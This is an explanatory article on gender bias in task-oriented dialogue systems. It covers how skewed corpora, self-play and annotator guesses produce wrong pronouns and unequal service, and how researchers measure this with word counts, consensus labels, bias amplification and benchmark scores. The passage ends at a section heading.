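# Gender bias in task-oriented dialogue systems: how it arises in training data and how it is measured

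## What task-oriented dialogue systems do and whose gender is involved

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to complete a specific task, such as booking a flight or finding a doctor. Unlike open-ended chat, these conversations have a goal, and an observer can check whether the system reached it. People give cues about gender throughout when they speak, give their names, mention relatives or ask for a doctor of a particular gender. Gender bias here means that a system treats or describes people unequally in response to those cues.

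Suppose a user types "I would like to find a movie for my mom." In *Step by Step to Fairness*, Su, Qian and colleagues (2023) pair this request with the same one for "my dad" and expect a fair system to give similarly helpful answers to both. The films may differ, but the system behaves unequally if it suggests a film for the father and reports no results for the mother. It makes a different kind of error if it finds a good film for the mother and then refers to her as "he". Gendered references are words or names in a dialogue, such as "mom", "she" and "actress", that present someone as a man, a woman or non-binary.

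### From a request to a response

Su and colleagues divide a task-oriented system into an API call model, a database and a response generation model. An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands that one program accepts from another. The API call model turns the user's words into one of these commands, which the system uses to search the database. The response generation model then writes a reply from the request, the command and the search results.

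In one of their examples, a user asks for a female psychiatrist in Fremont. The API call contains the city and the provider type "psychiatrist" but no gender, the database returns a record for Charles Dennis Barton, Jr, and the reply recommends that provider. When "female" becomes "male" in the request, the API call asks for the type "male therapist", the database has no match, and the reply says there are no results. The replies alone don't reveal the cause of this difference, which is that the API call model dropped the word "female" but included "male" in the provider type.

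Older systems used a longer chain of four modules. One interpreted the user's sentence, a second kept a running record of what the user wanted, a third chose the next action and a fourth put that action into words. Developers usually trained these modules one at a time, so they could not use an error in the final reply to correct the earlier modules. End-to-end training avoids this problem by training a single language model on recorded dialogues. Developers join the user's words, the API call and the database result into one text, and the model learns to continue that text until it has produced the reply. Any gender patterns in the recordings can then influence every step, from the API call to the wording of the reply.

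### Agents that call tools

Many current systems start from a general-purpose large language model. The developer gives the model a written policy and a set of tools, which are functions that read or change a database, and the model decides during the conversation which tool to use. These systems are called agents. Businesses now use them to answer service calls, and paying subscribers can have one call a business to book an appointment, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026).

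*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of these agents. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. One instruction begins "You are Mei Davis". This customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the only correct outcome is to return the bottle.

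The score for a conversation is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first check, r_action, is 1 if the final database matches the correct one. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. A courteous conversation that ends with the wrong item on the return list scores zero. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 1 and still break the policy, for example by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

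They also measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has an average score of 0.75, but its pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5, because only three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no failure. An unreliable agent will often help one user and fail the next by chance, so a single pair of different answers to the "mom" and "dad" requests is weak evidence of gender bias.

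Later versions keep the principle but cover more tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added telephone support, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as switching off airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Some of these customers have a persona that describes how well they understand the technology. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds spoken conversations and a banking domain, which is again scored on correct database updates rather than polished conversation. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, identified airline and retail tasks in the test that had no solution or no single right answer, and a scoring rule that left out trials in which the agent persistently returned an empty reply.

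None of this measures gender bias directly. Each retail or airline task ties one named customer to one request, so a difference in success between Mei Davis and a customer called John would mix the effect of the name with the difficulty of the request. A fair comparison needs the same request under both names. A live service also has no record of what the final database should be, so operators ask a language model to judge the transcript instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that these judgments often conflict with the database check.

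### The GuessWhat?! game

Research on gendered references in task-oriented dialogue has also used a much simpler task, a picture game for two players. In *GuessWhat?!*, De Vries, Pietquin and colleagues (2016) collected about 155,000 games from paid online workers. Both players see the same photograph, which contains three to twenty objects. The game randomly assigns one object to one player, the oracle. The other player, the questioner, asks yes-or-no questions to find out which object it is.

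The oracle may answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It gives the last answer when a question can't be answered, such as whether someone is wearing glasses when their face is out of view. The questioner sees the photograph but no list of objects. When the questioner is ready to guess, they receive the list and pick an object from it, and the game succeeds if the pick is right. Each question carries a small penalty, to encourage questions that rule out many objects at once. In one recorded game, the questioner learns from the first four questions that the object is not a person, that somebody is wearing or holding it, that it is a snowboard and that it is not the red one. The fifth question, whether the person in blue is holding it, identifies which snowboard it is.

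The game uses a photograph instead of a database and involves no shop or booking, but it still counts as task-oriented because the players talk to reach a goal, and anyone can check whether they reached it. Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) treat it this way in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*. They argue that a program trained only to predict the next line of a recorded game learns to imitate questions without planning to find the object, so they reward their program for finding it.

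The hidden object can be a person, and questions about other objects often mention people too. A program that plays the questioner must then choose between "he", "she" and a neutral phrase. It can succeed at the task even when it chooses wrongly. If a photograph shows one person holding a kite, "Is he holding it?" helps identify the kite even if that person is not a man.

### Whose gender is at stake

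*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. In its example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the names suggest that the addressee is a man and the speaker is a woman. In task-oriented dialogue, bias can harm the people in these roles in different ways.

Users seldom state their gender, but an account name, writing style or voice may suggest it, and the system may then help them less well. The person being spoken about, such as the mother who will watch the film, the psychiatrist or the figure in the photograph, is usually absent and so cannot correct the system when it uses the wrong word.

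Less obviously, gender bias can also affect the human agents in contact centres. Employers have long had reviewers grade a small sample of calls, and many now give the transcripts to a language model. The model answers questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" and drafts coaching notes. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, note that these grades influence pay and promotion. They test for gender bias by changing the agent's name and pronouns in a transcript and comparing the grades. The grading model is not a dialogue system, since it takes no part in the conversation, but it is relevant here because it judges the same kind of dialogue and its mistakes affect workers.

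Evidence about one of these people does not necessarily apply to the others. Replacing "mom" with "dad" changes the gender of the person spoken about but not the user's. A system could pass a test that makes this swap and still give worse service to women who use it.

### Identity, perception and words

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, distinguish gender identity, which a person defines for themselves, from perceived gender, which is what others observe. The two can differ, and perceived gender can also vary with what people observe. For example, people may take a woman called Alex for a man when they read her name and for a woman when they see her. Misgendering someone means addressing them in a way that contradicts their gender identity.

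The sense of gender a researcher needs depends on the harm being studied. Dong and Wang consider self-reported identity suitable for measuring wage differences, and perceived gender suitable for measuring how online recruiters treat candidates, since recruiters react to what they perceive. The same reasoning applies to dialogue systems. A system that has only a user's name can treat that user differently only because of what the name suggests. But whether it has misgendered the user depends on the user's identity, which the name does not establish.

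Language can also express gender in several ways. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, call the gender built into a word such as "mother" or "Mrs." lexical gender. Referential gender arises when a speaker uses a gendered expression, such as "she", for a particular individual. Grammatical gender is a system of noun classes found in many languages, though English is usually said to lack it. These all differ from social gender, the roles and traits that a society expects of men and women. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although the sentence contains no gendered words for a program to count. Gendered words also do not reliably indicate a person's gender identity. For example, some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

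The people in the photographs used in GuessWhat?! have not stated their gender, so annotators label the gender they perceive. A "wrong" pronoun in the game is one that conflicts with what viewers perceived.

### Describing people wrongly and serving them worse

When a dialogue system calls a woman "he", researchers class the error as a representational harm, which *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes as a portrayal that discriminates against a group or detracts from its social identity. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) treat this harm as the real-world effect of what a system says, distinct from the wording itself. Failing to find her a film is a quality-of-service harm, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a disparity in how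 useful a model is to users from different groups. If an unfair grade keeps a contact-centre worker from being promoted, the harm is allocational, since it concerns the distribution of opportunities or resources.

One mistake can cause more than one of these harms. Sicilia and Alikhani (2023) note in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data* that a wrong pronoun may leave the other party unsure who is meant, which can then delay the task.

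### Skewed data, unequal behaviour and the protected attribute

A corpus, or collection of recorded dialogues, can be skewed even if no single dialogue is faulty. For example, it may have many more conversations about male doctors than about female doctors, yet use the right pronouns in each. Sicilia and Alikhani call this kind of bias an "aggregate property" because it lies in the proportions. Unequal behaviour, by contrast, occurs when someone uses the system. A model trained on the skewed corpus might call every doctor "he", or it might use the context and get the pronouns right. Counting words in the corpus cannot show which will happen. Equal counts would not rule out unequal behaviour either, since men and women could appear equally often but in different roles.

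To compare a system's behaviour across genders, a researcher has to specify a protected attribute, the characteristic that divides the dialogues being compared. Sicilia and Alikhani write it as A, with A = 1 if the context of a dialogue exhibits the attribute and A = 0 if it does not. For example, if the attribute is female gender and the system is an educational program, a conversation about a female scientist has A = 1 and a conversation about science in general has A = 0. A = 0 therefore covers men, non-binary people and contexts that involve no one. A researcher who wants to know how a system treats men or non-binary people defines a separate attribute for each and repeats the comparison.

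In the science example, the topic determines A. In a photograph, A may be uncertain, and the formal definition allows for this by treating A as a random quantity that depends on the context. The notation does not specify whose gender A records, or in which of the senses above. Researchers have to choose both before they calculate anything, including the parity gap, which is the absolute difference between a system's average scores at A = 1 and at A = 0.

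## Gendered references in dialogue corpora and what models learn from them

Researchers usually check a corpus for gender skew with a word-list audit. They draw up one list of words for women and another for men, and a program counts how often words from each list occur. The result is usually two percentages: gendered words as a share of all words, and words for men as a share of the gendered words. For example, a corpus of 100,000 words with 600 words for men and 400 for women scores 1% and 60%.

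These scores depend on the word lists, so percentages from audits with different lists are hard to compare. In their study of GuessWhat?!, Sicilia and Alikhani used nine words for each gender. Their list for women has "she", "her", "hers", "woman", "girl", "gal" and the plurals, so a program using it would miss "lady" in "Is it the lady in the red coat?" Their list for men includes "guys", which people often say to a mixed group.

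### Counts from task-oriented and open-domain dialogue

Su and colleagues counted words for men, women and non-binary people in six well-known sources of task-oriented dialogue: Google SGD, MultiWOZ 2.2, the three Taskmaster sets, MetaLWOZ, MultiDoGO and MSR E2E. Words for men dominated in most of them. The tasks, such as reserving flights and choosing restaurants, rarely depend on anyone's gender, so they do little to explain the imbalance.

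Researchers had already found the same pattern in open-domain dialogue, meaning chat without a set task. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Queens are Powerful too*, audited six such corpora:

| Corpus | Words for men, as share of gendered words | Gendered words, as share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT | 73% | 0.9% |
| Reddit | 70% | 1.3% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 66% | 0.08% |
| Daily Dialog | 59% | 1.0% |
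| Empathetic Dialogues | 53% | 2.1% |
| ConvAI2 | 50% | 1.3% |

The male share of gendered words can mislead on its own. In Wizard of Wikipedia, about two-thirds of gendered words are male, but fewer than one word in a thousand is gendered, so the dataset contains few training examples for either gender.

LIGHT, the most skewed of the six, is a set of conversations from a fantasy adventure game. Paid online workers invented its characters and then wrote dialogues in their voices. They created 258 male characters, 159 female ones and 1,460 whose gender was not explicit. Dinan and colleagues later asked workers for new characters, told them to avoid stereotypes and showed them examples of adventurous women. The workers still wrote three times as many male characters as female ones. Paid workers have also written many task-oriented corpora, and their habits may be one source of the skew in those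 corpora.

In GuessWhat?!, men outnumber women by about two to one, with roughly 3,200 cases for men and 1,600 for women. Sicilia and Alikhani counted a photograph as showing a woman only if every human dialogue about it contained a word from the women's list, and applied the same rule to men. A photograph of a woman beside a bicycle is therefore left out of the women's count if one player found the bicycle without mentioning her. If players mention men more readily than women, or write "he" about figures they cannot see clearly, the ratio overstates how many men the photographs contain.

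### What a word count misses

Names are a common cue to gender in task-oriented dialogue, but general lists of gendered words leave them out. A request for an appointment with Charles Dennis Barton, Jr, the psychiatrist in the earlier example, contains no word from either of the GuessWhat?! lists. Counting gendered words also reveals little about the users' own gender, because customers mostly call themselves "I". A corpus could come entirely from male customers and still contain equal numbers of words for men and women.

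Writers sometimes use male words for a person whose gender is unknown or for people in general. In the earlier example of a person whose face is out of view, de Vries and colleagues word the question as "Is he wearing glasses?" Elsewhere they write that a questioner may want to confirm "that he has located the right object", although they mean any player. A program would count both as references to men. Dinan and colleagues describe this use of male words as a neutral standard and give the example of Neil Armstrong's "one giant leap for mankind". Some of the skew in a corpus may therefore come from this convention rather than the people described. But a model trained on such sentences still learns to write "he" about someone whose gender is unknown.

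Counts are also a poor measure of how a corpus portrays people. One LIGHT character, a farmer's wife, says that her husband "is a good man" who stays with her out of duty. "Husband" and "man" both add to the men's total, although the passage describes a woman. Across LIGHT's character descriptions, Dinan and colleagues counted 1,238 references to men and 439 to women, and they suspect that many characters are defined by their relationships to men. Replacing some of these words would even out the totals without changing the wife's role.

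Human review does not reliably catch gender bias. Three annotators checked each description for offensive content, and just over 2% of the descriptions were flagged by at least one annotator. The descriptions of a farmer's wife and of a daughter who spends most of her time on household chores were not flagged as sexist or offensive by any of the three.

### How a skewed corpus leads to a wrong word

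A model learns the rarer cases in a corpus less well because it has fewer examples of them. Sicilia and Alikhani call these cases the "long tail" of the data and give women in sports as an example. A model that has seen many men on snowboards but few women may not learn which details of a picture distinguish the women from the men.

When the details don't help, the model falls back on how common each word is. Suppose a picture game contains two photographs of a man for every photograph of a woman, and a program has to refer to the person as "he" or "she". Bayes' rule combines this ratio, called the prior, with the evidence in the picture:

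odds of man to woman = 2 × P(evidence | man) / P(evidence | woman)

Here P(evidence | man) is the probability of seeing this evidence if the person is a man. If the person is a distant silhouette that could equally well be a man or a woman, the fraction equals 1. The odds stay at 2 to 1, and the probability that the person is a man is two-thirds. The errors then depend on how the program turns this probability into a word:

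| Rule for choosing the word | Errors on men | Errors on women | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the likelier word | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Choose at random, with "he" two-thirds of the time | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Use a neutral phrase such as "the person" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Always using the more likely word produces fewer errors than choosing at random, but all the errors are about women. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would prefer this rule. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) make the same point about simple classifiers in *Men Also Like Shopping*. A classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced data learns to predict the majority label every time. The neutral phrase avoids the problem but is less useful when gender would help identify one person among several.

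A prior of 2 to 1 in favour of a man outweighs weak evidence that the person is a woman. Suppose the person has long hair, which is 1.5 times as common among the women in the photographs as among the men. The odds are then 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3 to 1, in favour of a man, so a program that always uses the more likely word still writes "he". It writes "she" only when the evidence favours a woman by more than 2 to 1. If the evidence favours a woman by 100 to 1, the prior hardly matters, because the odds are still 50 to 1 that the person is a woman. A skewed corpus therefore does the most harm when the picture is unclear, or when the model has not learned to use what the picture shows.

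### Bias amplification

A program that always uses the likelier word produces text that is more skewed than its training data. Zhao and colleagues call this bias amplification. They studied a model that labels photographs with an activity and the person performing it. For each activity, they defined the bias toward men as

b(activity, man) = c(activity, man) / [c(activity, man) + c(activity, woman)]

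where c is the number of photographs with that combination. In the training photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. When the trained model labelled new photographs, men made up only 16% of the people it identified as cooking. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the new photographs had the same proportions as the old ones.

For each activity, they took the gender that was in the majority in training and subtracted its training share from its share in the model's labels, then averaged the differences. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.66, or 0.18. The average over 212 activities was 0.050, and it rose to 0.072 for activities in which one gender had a training share above 70%. Only about 46% of the activities showed any amplification. A similar test on objects in MS COCO, the collection from which GuessWhat?! takes its photographs, gave an average of 0.036, with amplification for about two-thirds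 of the objects.

Because this measure compares proportions, it can miss errors about individuals. In the silhouette example, random choice produces "he" two-thirds of the time, which matches the share of men in the photographs. Amplification is then zero, even though the program uses the wrong word for two-thirds of the women. The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose has the same limit, because it adjusts a model's labels until their proportions are close to those in the training data. It reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects with almost no loss of accuracy, but it leaves the original skew in place.

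Dinan and colleagues found a similar tendency in dialogue. They trained a model on LIGHT and examined cases where the human reply contained words for women and none for men. The model still produced male words nearly 78% of the time. About 73% of all gendered words in LIGHT are male, so the model seems to have made little use of the conversation when choosing a gender. Some of these replies may have been reasonable, since a reply that differs from the human's could mention a man, but others were plainly inconsistent, such as "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

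### Reading gender from the setting

A model may also choose a gendered word based on the objects around a person. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, found early evidence of this in a model that captions photographs. They used MS COCO photographs, each with five captions written by people. A photograph counted as showing a woman if at least one caption contained "woman" and none contained "man", and the reverse for men. The resulting set had roughly three men for every woman. The ratio is lower in GuessWhat?!, which uses photographs from the same collection, so such ratios depend partly on how researchers select and label the pictures.

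Burns and colleagues trained an existing captioning model on this set in several ways and recorded how often it used a word for the wrong gender or a neutral word such as "person":

| Training method | Women: wrong gender | Women: neutral | Men: wrong gender | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.11% | 19.61% | 4.23% | 20.72% |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 33.80% | 18.54% | 4.38% | 19.72% |
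| Larger penalty for errors on gendered words | 29.82% | 9.58% | 6.98% | 5.17% |
| Equalizer, their own method | 12.99% | 29.63% | 4.61% | 36.37% |

With standard training, the model used the wrong gender eight times as often for women as for men. The overall error rate of 12.83% does not reveal this gap because most of the photographs are of men.

Showing the captioning model equal numbers of women and men barely helped. Burns and colleagues suggest this was because the combinations of people and objects remained unbalanced. A corpus can contain as many women as men and still show umbrellas mostly with women and motorcycles mostly with men. Men made up 40% of the references in human captions of photographs with a motorcycle and a person, compared with 81% in the model's captions. Balancing every combination would require an impractical amount of data.

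Burns and colleagues then looked for the part of each photograph that influenced the word choice. They covered one grid square at a time and measured how much less likely "man" or "woman" became in the human caption. With standard training, the most influential point lay on the person in only 42.8% of the photographs, compared with 21.3% for a point chosen at random. When it lay elsewhere, it was more often on an umbrella, bench or suitcase for "woman", and on a truck, couch or pizza for "man".

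They also covered the person completely, making the picture much like the silhouette in the earlier example. The model with standard training then mentioned men more than three times as often as women. In a workshop paper of the same name, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) report that the model also amplified the gender imbalance in captions of ordinary photographs. For every 100 captions mentioning only men, people wrote about 47 mentioning only women, and the model wrote about 27.

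When the person in a picture is covered, Equalizer penalises any difference between the probabilities the model gives to "man" and "woman". When the person is visible, it penalises giving the wrong word a high probability relative to the right one. The method cut errors on women by more than half. It also lowered the share of men correctly described as men from 75% to 59%, mostly because the model used neutral words instead. This drop matters very little in a game where "person" would do just as well.

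These error rates are for 2018 models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) reports that modern vision-language models agree almost perfectly with people about whether someone looks like a man or a woman, so current systems should make far fewer such mistakes in clear pictures. Unclear pictures remain a problem, as do text conversations where nobody has mentioned a person's gender.

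### Whether corpus counts predict behaviour

Researchers still use keyword counts to predict model behaviour. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares a small, child-oriented training corpus with the one used for BERT, an older language model. Gender was the most prominent topic counted, and the study takes the similar frequencies in the two corpora as a sign that models trained on them will respond alike to methods for reducing gender bias. Several studies from 2025 tested the underlying assumption that word frequencies largely determine behaviour.

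Girrbach and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared these shares with the behaviour of two kinds of model. For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, they measured whether the category's name matched images of women or men more closely. For Stable Diffusion, which creates images from text, they generated 100 pictures per category and counted the women.

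A straight line through the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories in CLIP, depending on the test images, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion. These strong relationships do not rule out amplification, because a straight line would also fit perfectly if a model exaggerated every skew in its training data by the same factor. Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that part of the unexplained variation comes from indirect associations, in which a word becomes associated with a gender through other words that often appear near it.

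*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found a looser connection between training data and output in systems that translate speech into Spanish, French and Italian, where many words for people have masculine and feminine forms. The training data had a clear masculine skew, but none of the models closely followed each term's gender pattern in the data. In Spanish, 221 of one model's 243 masculine choices matched the term's more common form. This is weaker evidence of term-by-term learning than it seems, because a model that preferred masculine forms in general would also match most of the time when most terms are more common in the masculine. The study concludes that the models had learned a broader bias, not just the frequencies of individual terms.

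Correlations like these cannot show that the corpus caused the behaviour. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the training text of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They measured bias with sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people identified by profession. In one, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the model has to decide who "she" is. The gender gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences where the pronoun matches the profession's gender stereotype and sentences where it does not.

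Nadkarni and colleagues chose professions for which the model showed bias and found the documents mentioning them in a short stretch of its training. They changed the pronouns in those documents to the less stereotypical gender, then repeated that stretch from a saved copy of the model. They also repeated it with the original documents, because two runs on identical text can give different results. Changing the pronouns reduced the bias in both a smaller and a larger version of the model, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women. This is good evidence that pronouns appearing alongside professions help to cause the bias, although the researchers do not consider them the only cause. The experiment covered only early training, so it does not show how much the same change would affect a finished model.

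The choice of corpus to audit also matters for task-oriented systems. Su and colleagues found that more training on skewed task-oriented corpora did not raise their measure of bias. The large general corpus used to pretrain a language model may matter more, but a company that builds an agent on someone else's model often cannot access that corpus.

### Training on machine-made dialogues

Developers can also train a system on conversations that programs generate, so that it does more than imitate recorded ones. But this can make the system's language less like what people would say.

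The GuessWhat?! program that Sicilia and Alikhani used as their baseline has three parts. An encoder summarises the picture and the conversation, a question generator writes the next question, and a guesser picks the object. All three learn first from human games and then through self-play, in which the program plays new games with an automated answerer.

When a program trains on recorded human games, it learns to imitate the players' questions. If a player wrote "Is she holding it?", training makes "she" more likely in that situation. Self-play games have no human question to imitate. As in the earlier kite example, the program can call a woman "he" and still find the object, so the result doesn't show that the word was wrong. Over many games, the program can keep or strengthen a default it learned from skewed human data.

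Sicilia and Alikhani compared this program with a version that also kept learning from human games during self-play. The words in the human games were chosen by people who could see the picture, and Sicilia and Alikhani assume that such people usually get gender right, a condition they call context-awareness. Adding these games reduced the share of dialogues with a repeated question from 58.2% to 47.5% and made both words and questions more varied. The program's success rate at finding the object rose only from 55.9% to 56.9%, so a developer tracking only task success could easily have missed the difference in language. Two human annotators judged that the version with human games used gendered words correctly more often for women, though somewhat less often for men.

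## How gender labels are obtained and why they are unreliable

GuessWhat?! experiments use players' judgements about gender twice. Programs learn from the questions that players typed. Researchers then use the players' words to label which pictures show women, and score the program's questions against those labels. If players habitually write "he" about distant skiers, the program learns to do the same, and the test counts this as correct. The same problem can arise in any dialogue research where the people who write the text also supply the labels.

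### The consensus label

The previous section described in words how Sicilia and Alikhani label photographs. To state their rule exactly, let v(d) equal 1 if dialogue d contains at least one of the words "she", "her", "hers", "woman", "women", "girl", "girls", "gal" or "gals", and 0 if it contains none. For a photograph with n human dialogues, the label for female gender is

A = v(d₁) × v(d₂) × … × v(dₙ)

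A single dialogue without a listed word therefore makes the label 0. The label for male gender follows the same rule with "he", "him", "his", "man", "men", "guy", "guys", "boy" and "boys". Because the two labels are separate, a photograph can have a 1 for both or for neither, as these invented cases show:

| Photograph and what the players wrote | Female label | Male label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman, with "she" or "woman" in every game | 1 | 0 |
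| A couple, with "man" and "woman" in every game | 1 | 1 |
| A man, with "he" in every game | 0 | 1 |
| A bowl of fruit | 0 | 0 |
| A woman with a bicycle, with "she" in one game and only the bicycle in another | 0 | 0 |
| A woman, with "she" in one game and "the person in red" in another | 0 | 0 |

A label of 1 is fairly clear. It means every player noticed that gender and found it useful in the game. A female label of 0 covers men, pictures without people, and any woman whom at least one player described in neutral terms. If a program later writes "she" about that woman, the test counts a correct word as an error. Neither list has a word for non-binary people, so a non-binary person in a photograph gets whatever gender the players perceive, or none.

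The number of games per photograph also affects the label. De Vries and colleagues collected an average of 2.3 dialogues per photograph, so the consensus often involves only two or three games. If each player independently has a 70% chance of using a listed word for the woman in a picture, she gets the label 70% of the time with one game, 49% with two and 34% with three. Players are also often looking for different objects in the same photograph, since the corpus has about 155,000 dialogues and 134,000 hidden objects. A woman who is the hidden object in one game may therefore be irrelevant in another.

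Sicilia and Alikhani acknowledge that other definitions are possible, but they chose this one because it makes the human dialogues fit the assumptions of their theory, above all that people who can see the picture use gendered words appropriately. That is reasonable for testing the theory, but it means the experiment cannot detect the players' mistakes. For the human check mentioned earlier, two college-educated native English speakers each read 50 dialogues per program. They judged whether the gendered words were correct and, where there were none, whether adding one would have helped. The paper does not report how often the two agreed.

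### How far annotators agree about photographs

Researchers have often labeled gender using the captions in MS COCO, the source of the GuessWhat?! photographs, and the results depend on the labeling rule. In *Balancing the Picture* (2023), a photograph counts as female if its captions contain words for women and none for men, and the reverse for male. This rule labels 25.8% of 118,287 training photographs as male, 9.9% as female and 64.2% as undefined, a group that includes pictures without people. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) requires a gendered word in two of the five captions. Its word list includes "lady" and "female", which the GuessWhat?! list lacks, but omits "she" and "her".

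Checks of these labels can show high agreement. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* cites 85.4% agreement between its rule and labels from people who were asked about gender directly. For *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020), three people reviewed 400 caption-based labels and by majority vote upheld 92% of those for women and 95% for men. Most of the conflicts involved people whose gender was vague or hidden, and whose caption writers had relied on the setting or on stereotypes.

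In a larger study, *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had three workers judge the gender of each of 28,315 people in COCO photographs. The researchers left out very small figures, accepted only experienced workers and mixed in test pictures with known answers. Workers could choose male, female or "unsure", and the majority answer became the label. This labelled 47.4% of the people male, 23.7% female and 26.6% unsure, with no consensus for another 2.2%. Workers contradicted each other most often about children, people with hidden faces and people who did not fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair.

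Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky then compared their results with 5,413 labels that earlier researchers had taken from captions containing "man" or "woman". The two sources agreed on 66.3% of these photographs and gave opposite genders for only 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% had no single reliable gender, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both a man and a woman. The workers could assign a gender to 10,780 photographs, but the caption rule had labelled only a third of these correctly. Caption-based labelling therefore seldom reverses a clearly visible gender. Its more common errors are labelling photographs to which viewers would not assign a single gender and missing ones they could easily label.

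About 63% of the workers were men, but this probably had little effect on the labels, because pairs of workers of different genders disagreed only slightly more than pairs of the same gender (an average difference of 0.112 against 0.109). The labels could still reflect stereotypes that men and women share.

### When annotators guess

Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, looked at COCO photographs in which every caption describes a single person. In one, a distant snowboarder is a woman in two captions, a man in two others and "a snowboarder" in the fifth. In another, a person carrying a surfboard is recognisably a woman, yet two of the five captions call her a man. These are the counts for photographs on which at least four captions agree about gender:

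| What the five captions say | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All five use a word for that gender | 5,058 | 3,012 |
| Four do, and one uses a neutral word | 3,199 | 1,345 |
| Four do, and one uses a word for the other gender | 47 | 77 |

Bhargava assumes that when four of a photograph's five captions agree on the person's gender, they are correct. On that assumption, at least one of the five caption writers mistook a woman for a man in 1.7% of the photographs of women, and a man for a woman in 0.6% of the photographs of men. Both rates are low, but the mistake is nearly three times as common for women.

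Neutral captions matter more for the consensus label, which requires unanimity. A single neutral caption would be enough to exclude a person, which would remove 39% of the men in the first two rows but only 31% of the women and lower the ratio of men to women from 1.9 to 1.7. If GuessWhat?! players write as caption writers do, the two-to-one ratio in that corpus may understate the proportion of men in the photographs. But players have a different task and may mention gender only when it distinguishes one person from another.

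Agreement between annotators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share an assumption. Three of the five captions for a blurry picture of a motorcycle stunt call the rider a man, and the other two use "person". The captions don't contradict each other, but nothing visible in the picture establishes the rider's gender. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, found the same kind of guess in another captioned collection. One photograph shows a man and a woman facing each other, and two of its five descriptions identify him as her boss. Van Miltenburg sorts such unwarranted inferences into six types, including occupation, relationship and ethnicity. Gender is not one of the six, but the warning that stereotypes can make descriptions "consistently biased" applies equally to gender.

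People also leave out what they take for granted. Van Miltenburg counted 504 white babies in the collection, and fewer than 1% of their photographs had a description that mentioned they were white. For Black babies, four out of 36 had a description that mentioned they were Black. Earlier language research cited in the paper found that people also mention gender more when it is unexpected, as in "female surgeon". The absence of a word like "woman" or "female" is therefore poor evidence that a photograph shows no woman.

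Annotators sometimes label a person's gender when they cannot see it. *REVISE* (2020) examined COCO photographs in which the person is too small to identify or has no detectable face, and found that 77% had a male label. It concludes that annotators treat male as the norm. The overall proportions weaken this conclusion somewhat, because men make up about 72% of the gendered photographs in *Balancing the Picture*. Annotators may have simply guessed at roughly the usual rate, though the two studies used different rules.

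People make similar guesses from usernames. For *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), people judged the gender of users from their names on a programmers' forum, including 17 names that an automatic tool could not classify. They labelled 14 of these male and three female. Most programmers are men, so these guesses may often be right, but the names contributed little to them.

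Annotators can also disagree about whether a text refers to gender at all. For *GENDIS* (2026), annotators read 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria and decided whether each comment referred to gender. Their agreement ranged from moderate to substantial and varied by country. They agreed less on whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. *GENDIS* kept every individual judgement and studied the disagreements, which a majority vote would have hidden.

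### First names

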